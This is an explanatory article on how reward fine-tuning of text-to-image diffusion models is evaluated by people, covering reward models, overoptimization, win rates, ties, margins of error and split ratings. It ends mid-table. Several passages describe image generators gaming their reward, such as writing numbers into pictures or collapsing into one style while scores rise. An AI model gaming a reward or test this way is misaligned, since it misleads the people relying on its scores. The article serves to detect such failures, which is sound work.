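# Human evaluation of text-to-image models fine-tuned on reward scores

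## Reward fine-tuning, overoptimization and the purpose of a human check

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on very many captioned images. They often then train it further so that its pictures score higher on a reward model, a second program that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number meant to stand in for human judgement. This further training is called reward fine-tuning, and the model before this step is called the base model.

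Fine-tuning on a reward score improves the images up to a point. After that, the score keeps rising while the images get worse, and developers who watch only the score will not notice. So developers compute other automatic scores, and many also ask people to judge the images. The question they ask matters a good deal, because people who pick the nicer of two images and people who search an image for extra fingers can reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

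### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to real images, in amounts ranging from a faint grain to pure static, and have a neural network predict the added noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new image, the program starts from static. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the program removes part of it, until a clean image is left. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used 50 such steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open model. Different starting static gives a different image for the same prompt.

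Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that the early steps of diffusion fix the layout and the large shapes, and the late ones fill in texture and colour. Newer generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a closely related method called flow matching. The network predicts a direction from noise towards an image, and the starting noise alone determines the result.

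Nothing in this first round of training tells the network what people like. It learns what its training images look like, dull and ugly ones included. Reward fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights θ to raise a different quantity:

J(θ) = E[ r(x₀, c) ]

Here c is a prompt, x₀ is the finished image the model makes for it, r is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and starting noise.

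### Two routes to a higher score

One approach relies on the reward model usually being a neural network too. This lets researchers calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would change the score, and carry that calculation (the gradient) back through the generator to its weights. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did this with a method called ReFL, which stops generation at a random late step, predicts the finished image in one jump, scores the prediction and adjusts the weights. The step has to be late because, in their tests, the scores only separated good images from bad ones after about 30 of 40 steps.

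DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, scores the finished image instead. The gradient can in principle travel back through all 50 steps, but it tends to explode over so long a chain, and they got better results by going back through only the last step. On HPSv2, one of the scores described below, the base model averaged 0.270, the 50-step version 0.303 and the one-step version 0.347. Shen and colleagues think this reliance on late steps is a weakness because it makes it easy for training to exploit any quirks of colour and texture in the reward model.

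The other route is reinforcement learning, which needs no gradient from the reward. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as a decision in a sequence, with a reward only at the end. Its method, DDPO, generates a batch of images, scores them, and makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. Any number can serve as the reward, even the size of the compressed image file. However, Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised one aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

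Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, carried reinforcement learning over to flow matching. For each prompt their model makes a group of images, and what counts is how each one compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (image's reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The model has to try different things for this to work, so Flow-GRPO adds some randomness to every step of the otherwise fixed path. It also uses a KL penalty, a term that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the base model. *DanceGRPO* (2025) applies the same group comparison to diffusion and flow models, for images and for video. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes explosive growth around Flow-GRPO since mid-2025.

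*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a third approach, Diffusion-DPO, which uses no reward model and trains the generator directly on pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other.

### What the common scores measure

Five automatic scores recur, sometimes as the training reward and sometimes as a check on the result. Several build on CLIP, a network that converts images and texts into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists.

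The LAION aesthetic predictor is the simplest. According to Black and colleagues, it is a linear model on top of CLIP embeddings, trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated images are mostly artworks. It does not use the prompt, so an attractive image is not scored lower for showing the wrong thing.

ImageReward comes from trained annotators. Xu and colleagues took 8,878 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that real users had typed. The annotators first rated how well each image matched its prompt and how good its quality was, and then ranked the images, which gave 136,892 compared pairs. For each pair the training minimizes

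−log σ( f(better image) − f(worse image) )

where f is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is small when the preferred image scores well above the other. Only the order matters, and the network gets no information about why people preferred one image.

PickScore uses the same principle with a different group of people. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people wrote their own prompts and chose between two images, then fine-tuned a CLIP model on 583,747 of these examples. The resulting model, PickScore, predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human annotators who had not written the prompts. *Pick-a-Pic* also reports that PickScore sometimes favored the prettier image over the one that better matched the prompt.

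HPSv2 is a CLIP model too. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected 798,090 choices from 57 contractors, over images from nine generators plus some real photographs. *HPSv3* (2025), the paper on its successor, reports that this data lacks high-quality photographs and images from current leading generators. Anyone who uses HPSv2 to train FLUX.1 is therefore relying on its rankings of a kind of image that was rare in its training data.

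Unlike the other scores, GenEval does not use a model of taste. Its prompts describe things like four giraffes, or a bench to the left of a bear. An object detector finds the objects in the image, and the benchmark checks their number, colour and position, so an ugly image passes if these match the prompt.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization, which many papers call reward hacking, occurs when the training reward (the score that fine-tuning optimizes) keeps rising while the images stop improving, or get worse, in the ways people care about. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) describe it as what happens when training on an imperfect proxy for the real goal worsens performance on that goal. The invented figures below illustrate the pattern. The win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people prefer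 the fine-tuned model's image to the base model's.

| Training step (invented example) | Training reward | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.29 | 60% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 66% |
| 600 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 800 | 0.34 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 35% |

The reward column shows no sign of a problem at any step, but people's preference for the fine-tuned model peaks at step 400, and its lead over the base model is gone by step 800. A team that ran only one comparison, at step 600, would report a 61% win rate and call the training a success, even though the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from step 400 was better.

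Some cases of overoptimization are obvious without a study. When Black and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress, the model ended up producing noise. When they used a vision-language model to reward images for showing the right number of animals, the image model learned to write something like the number into the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. For the sample images in their paper, they chose by eye the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate, which is an informal human check.

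Milder cases are harder to spot. Clark and colleagues found that long training on the LAION predictor made the model produce nearly the same image over and over. A model they trained on several rewards at once sometimes drew rich, detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. A rater voting quickly might well prefer any one of these pictures.

### Why a held-out score can miss the damage

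A held-out score, meaning an automatic score not used in training, is a cheaper safeguard than human evaluation and sometimes detects overoptimization. Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward and tracked the LAION score, which fell within 25,000 reward queries for the prompt "four wolves in the park". Liu and colleagues saw a much larger drop when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval without a KL penalty. GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, while ImageReward fell from 0.87 to 0.44 and DeQA, a score for image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, accuracy was just as high and DeQA fell only to 4.01.

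Then they trained the same model on PickScore, again without the penalty, and the alarm stayed silent. All four held-out scores went up:

| Held-out score | Base model | After training on PickScore, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic | 5.39 | 6.15 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.16 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.24 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.57 |

Yet the model had collapsed into a single style, and different starting noise gave almost identical pictures. Liu and colleagues suspect that PickScore and the held-out scores overlap. Another, simpler reason the scores did not reflect the loss of variety is that they rate one image at a time, and sameness shows only across several. A human rater who sees one image per prompt has the same limitation.

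It is reasonable to suspect that PickScore and HPSv2 overlap, because both start from the same version of CLIP and learn from people's choices between pairs of images. When Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore alone, HPSv2 rose from 0.270 to 0.287. The rise may reflect better pictures or a bias that the two scores share, and it is not possible to tell which from the number alone. The overlap varies between pairs of scores. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a generator that does not use diffusion, on HPSv2, the LAION score rose along with the reward, the object-detection score fell, and PickScore showed no steady trend.

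Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed regions. Because these biases differ, a model that has drifted towards red under HPSv2 might still lose points on PickScore. But Shen and colleagues also cite earlier findings that reward models of this kind tend to prefer smooth images with little detail. If the training reward and the held-out score both favour smoothness, waxy skin will raise both. In their own tests, human raters gave FLUX.1 fewer top marks for realism after ReFL training, even though its PickScore and ImageReward scores had both risen.

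A held-out score can also fail when it shares no preference with the reward, if neither penalizes a particular defect. Hong and colleagues argue that none of the rewards they trained on penalizes distorted structure, such as a duplicated limb.

### What people are asked to judge

Human raters may also judge different things, because "better" can refer to at least three qualities. Aesthetics is how pleasing an image looks, apart from its prompt. Faithfulness, which many papers call alignment, is how well the image shows what the prompt asks for. Realism, which some papers call fidelity, is how well the image avoids distortions and an artificial look.

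Suppose a model is given the prompt "a photo of a red bicycle against a white wall" and returns a beautifully composed image that matches it, in golden evening light, but the spokes merge into the frame and the paint shines like wet plastic. The image is good on aesthetics and faithfulness but bad on realism. A rater who has two seconds and is asked only "which do you prefer?" may well choose it over a plainer, more realistic picture.

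Reward models inherit this mixture. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators' preferences could reflect both the match to the prompt and visual appeal, which sometimes conflict. HPSv2 combines them into one score.

Raters also disagree with each other, so human studies often report how much they agree. The raw percentage overstates their consistency, because two raters choosing between two images at random would agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this chance agreement.

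α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and below 0 when they agree less often than that. For ratings on a scale, alpha can count ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

Wu and colleagues report agreement as raw percentages, which can be roughly converted to alpha by assuming that the left and right images win equally often, so that chance disagreement is 50%. Their annotators agreed 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0, which gives an alpha of about 0.30. For Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, a much weaker model, they agreed 93.1% of the time, which gives an alpha of about 0.86. The annotators came from the same team in both cases, so a low alpha can result from similar models as well as from careless raters, and neighbouring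 checkpoints of one training run are usually similar.

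## Side-by-side comparisons with the base model

In most human studies of reward fine-tuning, a rater sees two images for the same prompt, one from the base model and one from the fine-tuned model, and picks the better one. Papers on new training methods often lead with the resulting win rate, which is easy to overinterpret.

### How a comparison runs

The team starts with prompts that it did not use in training. For each prompt, the base and fine-tuned models generate an image from the same random seed, so both start from the same noise. This removes some chance differences in details such as pose or background. The team should also show the first image each model produces, because picking the best of several hides failures.

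The rater sees the prompt and both images under neutral labels such as A and B, so that nobody can favour the fine-tuned model just because it is new. Software shuffles which image appears on the left, because hurried raters may click one side without comparing the images. Suppose that the two models are equally good and that 10% of all votes go to the left image whatever it shows. The fine-tuned model would get 55% of the votes if it always appeared on the left, but 50% if the sides were shuffled.

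In the simplest version, several people look at each pair of images and say which one they prefer. The team can take the majority as the verdict on the pair or count all the votes, and this choice affects the win rate. If every rater has a 60% chance of picking the fine-tuned image on every pair, counting votes gives a win rate of 60%, a majority of three gives 65% and a majority of five gives 68%. The gap shrinks when raters mostly agree with each other, but majority verdicts can still give a higher win rate than raw votes on the same data.

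Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) document their version of the protocol unusually well in *Alchemist*. They trained five versions of Stable Diffusion on 3,350 carefully filtered images with captions rather than on a reward score, but the evaluation would work just as well on a reward-tuned model.

Three professional assessors, who had received detailed instructions and taken an entry test, judged each pair independently. They compared the images on relevance to the prompt, aesthetic quality, complexity and fidelity (here, freedom from defects). They could declare a tie on any criterion, and the majority decided each result. The final comparison used 500 prompts, none of which were among the 128 used to choose the training settings.

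Startsev and colleagues then ran a two-sided binomial test on each criterion. The test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction, if the two models were equally good. They treated a result as significant when that probability was below 5%. With 500 clear verdicts, a win rate is significant if it is at least about 54.5% or at most about 45.5%.

A two-sided test can detect damage as well as improvement. The fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large won 62% of comparisons with its base model on aesthetics and 72% on complexity, but only 41% on fidelity. ImageReward rose from 1.01 to 1.12 and HPSv2 from 0.298 to 0.299, so neither score reflected the extra defects.

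### Ties

The way a team counts ties can move the fine-tuned model's win rate from below 50% to well above it. Suppose the model wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 25. Its win rate is 45% if the team counts a tie as a failure to win, 57.5% if a tie gives half a win to each model, and 60% if the team drops ties.

Splitting ties evenly between the two models is probably the safest default. Their win rates then add up to 100%, and many ties pull the result towards 50%, as they should. Dropping ties exaggerates the difference between models whose images usually look alike. Some teams offer no tie button, which has much the same effect as splitting ties if undecided raters pick at random. Readers can recalculate the win rates themselves if the paper reports the number of wins, losses and ties.

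### The margin of error

A win rate from a sample of prompts comes with a margin of error. For n independent votes and a win rate p, the 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

If each of 300 prompts gets five votes and the fine-tuned model wins 58% of the 1,500 votes, the margin of error is about 2.5 points. The true win rate plausibly lies between 55.5% and 60.5%.

That calculation treats the five votes on a prompt as if they came from five different prompts. In practice they tend to go the same way, because one of the two images often is better. If the votes on a pair have a correlation of ρ and there are m of them, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

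design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five votes and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The margin of error grows by a factor of √2.2, from 2.5 points to about 3.7, and the 1,500 votes provide only as much information as about 680 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed on 65.3% of image pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 if both options are equally likely to win.

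Adding prompts reduces the margin of error more than adding votes per prompt. If votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, 300 prompts would leave a margin of 3.1 points even with unlimited votes, while 1,500 prompts with one vote each would reduce it to 2.5.

### Early tests of ReFL and its rivals

Xu and colleagues ran one of the first such studies in 2023 to test ReFL on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used 466 prompts from real users and 90 deliberately difficult ones from a benchmark. Unlike in the plain protocol, annotators ranked the images from all the methods for each prompt, and the team derived the pairwise wins from those rankings.

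Xu and colleagues describe this procedure as consistent with an earlier comparison of six generators in the same paper. For that comparison, they picked the best of ten images from each model and then did the ranking themselves. If the ReFL test kept the picking step, it compared each model at its best, and its results reflect little of how often each one failed.

The methods compared with ReFL included two that use the same reward model. Reward-weighted training gives high-scoring images more influence on the generator. RAFT has the generator produce many images, trains it on the highest-scoring ones, and repeats the cycle.

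| Method | Win rate over the base model, user prompts | Win rate over the base model, benchmark prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.79% | 58.49% |
| Reward-weighted training | 39.52% | 43.33% |
| RAFT, first round | 49.86% | 42.31% |
| RAFT, second round | 30.85% | 33.02% |
| RAFT, third round | 20.97% | 26.19% |

If each prompt counts as one judgment, ReFL's margin is about 4.5 points on the user prompts and 10 points on the benchmark prompts. The larger prompt set is big enough to show a real but modest improvement.

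RAFT is the more relevant case for overoptimization. It roughly tied with the base model on user prompts after one round, then got steadily worse until people preferred its images in only about one comparison in five. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Comparing a model with its base can therefore reveal damage, at least when it is severe and the team tests more than once.

### A comparison of five training methods

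In January 2024, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues at Pinterest and MIT published a larger test in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with a method related to DDPO, using ImageReward as the training reward and 1.5 million user prompts. They also reimplemented ReFL, DRaFT, RAFT and reward-weighted training, and trained each on the same prompts until its reward stopped rising, except for RAFT, whose training diverged.

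The human study used 400 prompts, 300 from DiffusionDB and 100 from PartiPrompts, a benchmark with many kinds of difficult prompt. Both images in a pair came from the same seed, and five hired raters judged each pair. They chose which image had better quality, which matched the prompt better and which they preferred overall. Raters in the Diffusion-DPO study answered much the same questions. In this study, raters could also answer that the two images were similar.

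Raters preferred the new model's images to the base model's 80.3% of the time. Even with a correlation of 0.3 between votes, the margin of error is at most about three points, so chance cannot explain the preference. Shared standards might explain a little of it, because Zhang and colleagues trained their raters with guidelines adapted from ImageReward's annotation document. The raters therefore learned to judge images much as the annotators whose ratings shaped the training reward had.

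In spite of this, the raters and the scores disagreed about the other methods. The scores below are averages on the DiffusionDB prompts.

| Method | Training reward (ImageReward) | Held-out aesthetic score | Rank with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.170 | 5.783 | not ranked |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
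| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest training reward, 1.290 against 0.845 for the method raters liked best, but raters ranked ReFL fourth of five. The held-out aesthetic score was no better at predicting their preferences. RAFT had the second-highest aesthetic score, but raters ranked it last. Both scores ordered the methods the same way on PartiPrompts as on DiffusionDB, so the choice of prompts does not explain the mismatch.

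Among the four older methods, ReFL had the highest training reward and RAFT had the highest aesthetic score, but raters liked these two least. Both models had a higher aesthetic score than the base model, so there was no drop to raise suspicion. The rank correlation with the human order (1 means identical orders, 0 means unrelated ones) is 0.3 for the training reward and 0.1 for the aesthetic score, although five methods are too few for a precise figure.

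Zhang and colleagues show that as ReFL's reward rose, its images filled with excessive detail and fine, grainy noise. They suspect that methods that follow the reward model's gradient directly, such as ReFL and DRaFT, are more prone to this than reinforcement learning.

The human ranking is less reliable than it looks. The only comparisons of these methods described in the paper set its own model against one opponent at a time. The order of the other four presumably reflects how often each lost to that model, and no rater saw a ReFL image next to one from DRaFT or RAFT. Such an order is reliable only if a model that does better against the common opponent would also win a direct comparison. That often holds, but it can fail when models have different faults. One might lose to the common opponent because of noise and another because it ignores the prompt, and raters might weigh those faults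 differently when comparing the two directly.

The ranking also doesn't show the size of the gaps, so second and fourth place might be a few votes apart. The base model isn't ranked, so ReFL could have come fourth and still have beaten the model it started from. First place for the authors' own method is the best-supported result in the table because that method was compared directly with every rival, though it was also the result they were hoping for.

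Reward-weighted training finished two places above ReFL in the 2024 study, whereas in the 2023 study ReFL beat the base model and reward-weighted training lost to it. The studies used different base models, prompts and raters, so there may be several reasons for the difference, but the length of training is a plausible one. Xu and colleagues gave every method a single pass over its training data, with at most 20,000 samples. Zhang and colleagues trained until the reward levelled off, which risks overoptimization when a method is good at exploiting the reward model.

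### Recent practice

The basic protocol has changed little since then. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (ICML 2026), Ba, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with a method they designed to prevent overoptimization. The method combines several rewards and sets a separate target for each prompt, because some prompts cannot reach as high a score as others. During training, a vision-language model checks the images for early signs of damage, and the method drops whichever reward seems responsible.

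Ten annotators compared pairs of images for 300 random DiffusionDB prompts, with each pair in random order, considering both faithfulness and visual appeal. The abstract reports a win rate of nearly 80%, but this was against a model that Ba and colleagues had trained on a weighted sum of four rewards, not the base model.

| Opponent | Win rate of Ba and colleagues' model |
|---|---|
| Base model | 76.34% |
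| Model trained on four rewards in a weighted sum | 79.57% |
| Model trained on HPS alone | 74.19% |
| Model trained on HP alone | 61.29% |

HPS is the human preference score from the HPSv2 family, and HP is a newer preference score from some of the paper's researchers. The closest result was against the model trained on HP, one of the two rewards that the paper's method kept to the end.

The win rates also indirectly compare the models that lost to Ba and colleagues' model. The base model won 23.66% of its comparisons with that model, the HPS-trained model won 25.81% and the four-reward model won 20.43%. Against this common opponent, two kinds of reward fine-tuning did about as well as no fine-tuning. Yet the HPS-trained model had improved on two scores it was not trained on, with ImageReward rising from 1.150 to 1.179 and the aesthetic score from 6.28 to 6.34. PickScore, which was also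 held out, fell slightly from 22.74 to 22.69. The indirect comparison is suggestive at best because, like the 2024 ranking, it assumes that preferences are consistent.

Every human win rate in the study also corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 93. For example, 76.34% is 71 out of 93, and 61.29% is 57 out of 93. That does not fit 300 prompts, or 3,000 votes from ten annotators, and dropping ties would be unlikely to leave the same total for every opponent. If each comparison rests on 93 verdicts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points against the base model and ten against the HP-trained one. The win over the base model would still be secure, but the win over the HP-trained model would only just be statistically significant.

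Ba and colleagues also use "win rate" for the share of prompts on which their model's image gets a higher automatic score than the base model's. Their model's win rate by this measure was 85.23% on HP. This figure involves no human judgments, so before comparing win rates between papers, it is worth checking whether people or an automatic score judged the images.

Some current studies are much smaller. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, asked reviewers to choose the best of three images for each of 40 prompts. One image came from DanceGRPO and the other two from variants of the paper's new method. The variants received 37.5% and 35.0% of the choices, and DanceGRPO 27.5%.

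Luo and colleagues report that reviewers preferred their method 72.5% of the time, but this figure combines its two variants. If all three models were equally good, any two would together get 66.7%. If each prompt counts once, the models win 15, 14 and 11 prompts, a split that could easily be due to chance. The base model, FLUX.1, was not among the options, so reviewers could not say whether they preferred it to all three.

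### What a win over the base model leaves open

A win over the base model means that people prefer the fine-tuned images to the base model's, but the fine-tuned model may still be past its best. The hypothetical model that peaked at step 400, for example, still won comfortably at step 600. Even with a second study, a decline like this is hard to detect unless it is large, because the results of two separate studies with 300 prompts and five votes per prompt have to differ by about five points before the difference can be distinguished from noise. Xu and colleagues found RAFT's decline because they tested it after every round, and some later teams compare checkpoints with each other instead of with the base model.

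A weak base model also makes any method look better. In *Alchemist*, Startsev and colleagues fine-tuned every generator on the same 3,350 images and used the same evaluation protocol. On aesthetics, the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 won 69% of comparisons with its base, while the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium won 57%. Older models seem to leave more room for improvement, although Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large reached 62%. ReFL's 58.79% over Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Ba and colleagues' 76.34% over Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo can't be used to rank the two methods, because the base models differ.

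One way around this is to add a comparison model that stays the same across studies. Startsev and colleagues compared two of their models with FLUX.1, a strong outside model, before and after fine-tuning the two, which shows how much each model's performance relative to FLUX.1 changed.

Comparisons with other models should supplement the comparison with the base model, not replace it. When assessors compared the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a version trained on a different image collection, the fine-tuned model won 55% of the verdicts on defects, but it had won only 41% against its own base. Reporting only the first comparison would have suggested that the model had improved on defects, when it had become worse.

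Lost variety is harder to detect in these comparisons, because a pair of single images cannot show it. A rater who sees one image from the collapsed Flow-GRPO model (trained on PickScore without a KL penalty) beside one from the base model may reasonably prefer the collapsed model's image. The same could happen on every prompt, giving the model an excellent win rate. Someone who rates dozens of pairs might notice the recurring style, but the form has no question about it. Adding raters does not help, since each vote still concerns one image per model.

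In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues measured such a loss by sorting generated people into four skin-tone groups and calculating how far the shares were from an even split. A distance of 0 means the split is even, and 0.87 means everyone falls into one group. Training on ImageReward alone raised this distance from 0.567 to 0.659, so the generated people became less varied in skin tone while the model's preference score improved.

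### Showing several images per prompt

The remedy is to show raters more than one image from each model. Zhang and colleagues did this for a version of their model trained to produce a more even mix of skin tones. For a prompt such as "a portrait of a chemist", raters saw two sets of six images, each from a different model using the same seeds. They then chose the set with the more diverse skin tones.

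The same layout would work for other kinds of variety, but raters will mostly notice what the question asks about. Six portraits with an even mix of skin tones can still share one pose, background and lighting scheme. To catch a collapse like the one under PickScore, a team could ask raters which set is more varied. It would also need to ask which set they prefer, because varied images can still be bad. It would also be useful to build sets from one model's images for several unrelated prompts, since a house style is easiest to see when a teapot, a wolf and a city street all have the same golden glow.

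Sets take raters longer to judge because they contain twelve images instead of two. Six images per model are enough to reveal a complete collapse, but often too few to reveal a milder narrowing. If a base model draws half of its doctors as women and the fine-tuned model draws only a fifth, about a third of the fine-tuned model's sets of six will still contain two or more women, and a rater who sees one of those sets might notice nothing unusual. Detecting a change of that size takes many prompts, just as it does with single pairs.

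## Separate ratings of aesthetics, faithfulness and realism

An overall vote combines aesthetics, faithfulness and realism, so a model's win rate can rise even when fine-tuning has made its images less faithful to their prompts.

Suppose raters prefer the fine-tuned model's images 70% of the time on aesthetics but only 40% of the time on faithfulness. If looks decide 60% of their overall choices and faithfulness decides the rest, the overall win rate is

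0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%

Another model could reach 58% by winning 58% of comparisons on both aesthetics and faithfulness. The two models have the same total, but only the first has become worse at following prompts. Its users may also weigh the two qualities differently from the raters. For example, someone who needs a picture of four giraffes can't use a picture of three, however beautiful it is.

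Researchers can detect this loss by asking raters about each quality separately. Some show raters two images side by side and ask several questions. Others have raters grade every image on a scale for each quality, which makes it easier to evaluate five or six models at once.

### The first split questions

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to get colours, numbers and backgrounds right. Two people rated about 27,500 images as good or bad matches to their prompts. The team trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to weight the generator's training. The ratings mainly measured faithfulness, so the reward did little to keep the images attractive or realistic.

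Nine raters saw two sets of four images for each of 120 prompts, one set from the base model and one from the fine-tuned model. They chose which set matched the prompt better and which had better image quality, and could declare a tie on either question. Half the prompts named objects, such as tigers and wolves, that were missing from the reward model's training data.

Lee and colleagues highlight the prompts on which at least seven of the nine raters chose the same model. By this standard, the fine-tuned model won on faithfulness for 50% of the prompts. On image quality, it won 12 prompts (10%) and the base model won 18 (15%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time, though Lee and colleagues describe it as a mild loss of quality.

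A second comparison in the same paper is more convincing. The team used rejection sampling, generating 16 images per prompt with the base model and keeping the four that the reward model scored highest. This uses the same reward but leaves the generator unchanged. The fine-tuned model beat these images on faithfulness by 20% to 10% but lost on image quality by 3% to 20%. The quality result is roughly 4 prompts against 24, which is very unlikely to be chance. Raters had found no visible loss of quality when they compared images picked by reward with random ones, so the damage probably came from training the generator towards the reward. A single question about overall preference would not have separated the gain in faithfulness from the loss in quality.

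FID, an automatic measure of how far a model's images as a group are from real photographs, also worsened from 13.97 to 16.76 (lower is better). It reached 26.59 when the team trained only on the images that people had marked.

Raters agreed much less about quality than about faithfulness. On colour prompts from the training set, the fine-tuned model won 58.9% of votes on faithfulness, with a spread of 19.5 points, and 53.9% on quality, with a spread of 39.4 points. If these are spreads between raters, as they appear to be, some raters preferred the quality of the fine-tuned images nearly every time and others hardly ever did. Raters can easily see whether a rabbit is green, but "image quality" can mean sharpness, beauty or realism, and raters may have interpreted it differently.

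Later in 2023, Fan, Watkins and colleagues asked eight raters the same two questions in *DPOK*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 using reinforcement learning with ImageReward as the reward and a KL penalty, training on one prompt at a time, such as "A green colored rabbit". The raters compared sets of four images from this model with sets from a model the team had trained on the same reward with a supervised method. They chose the reinforcement learning model more often on both questions.

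That human comparison did not include the base model. The supervised model sometimes had a lower LAION score than the base model, so the reinforcement learning model could have beaten the supervised model and still have lost some quality relative to the base model. Fan and colleagues also found that training without the KL penalty could produce garish colours and unnatural shapes, but they based this on sample images and the LAION score, not on human ratings.

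Wallace, Dang and colleagues, in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced Diffusion-DPO, added an overall question to the other two. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared images from the larger model SDXL before and after training, and answered:

- "Which image do you prefer given the prompt?"
- "Which image is more visually appealing?"
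- "Which image better fits the text description?"

Raters were meant to ignore the prompt when answering the second question, on visual appeal. Each comparison got five answers per question, and the majority decided the result. The fine-tuned model was preferred overall on 70.0% of the 1,632 PartiPrompts and 64.7% of 3,200 HPSv2 benchmark prompts. Wallace and colleagues report similar results for appeal and for fit to the prompt, so a hidden trade-off between them is unlikely.

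Wallace and colleagues did not ask raters about realism. A rater who noticed waxy skin could report it only by judging the image less appealing, and many people may find such an image more appealing. They observe that the most common preference was for energetic, dramatic pictures.

A further experiment used automatic scores to label the better image in each training pair. Fine-tuning on the LAION predictor's labels made images more visually appealing but lowered their CLIP scores, which measure how well an image fits its prompt. Separate questions should detect this trade-off, although the evidence here came from automatic scores rather than people.

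### Four grades for six versions of FLUX.1

In September 2025, Shen and colleagues had people grade images from FLUX.1-dev, the open version of FLUX.1, and from five fine-tuned versions of it. Three were fine-tuned with the existing methods ReFL, DanceGRPO and DRaFT-LV (a variant of DRaFT with less noisy gradients), and two with the group's own methods, Direct-Align and SRPO.

Direct-Align adds known noise to a finished image, so it can recover a clean image in one step, even from an early and very noisy stage. Training can therefore change the early steps of generation as well as the late ones.

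SRPO builds on Direct-Align and changes the reward. It scores each image twice, with different words in front of the prompt:

reward = r(image, wanted words + prompt) − r(image, unwanted words + prompt)

The wanted words might describe a realistic photo and the unwanted words a computer rendering. If the reward model gives red images higher scores whatever the words, that bias adds about the same amount to both scores and mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

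All five versions used HPSv2.1, a later release of HPSv2, as the reward model. The automatic scores come from the 3,200 prompts of the HPSv2 benchmark. The human grades come from 500 of those prompts, 125 from each of the benchmark's four style categories. For each prompt, five annotators graded faithfulness, realism, detail and aesthetics as excellent, good, pass or fail.

Under the written instructions, an image is excellent on faithfulness if it shows more than 90% of the elements in the prompt in the right style, and good if it shows 70% to 90%. Its realism grade drops one level for each listed flaw that stands out against the other images, such as an oily surface, overly simple texture or an unnatural highlight along an edge. It is excellent on aesthetics only if the annotator would want to save it as wallpaper or share it. The overall grade is excellent only if all four separate grades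 are.

The last three columns of the table show the percentage of images that annotators graded excellent.

| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | DeQA | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (base) | 22.671 | 1.115 | 4.292 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 22.975 | 1.195 | 4.299 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 22.932 | 1.178 | 4.236 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
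| DanceGRPO | 22.803 | 1.218 | 4.353 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
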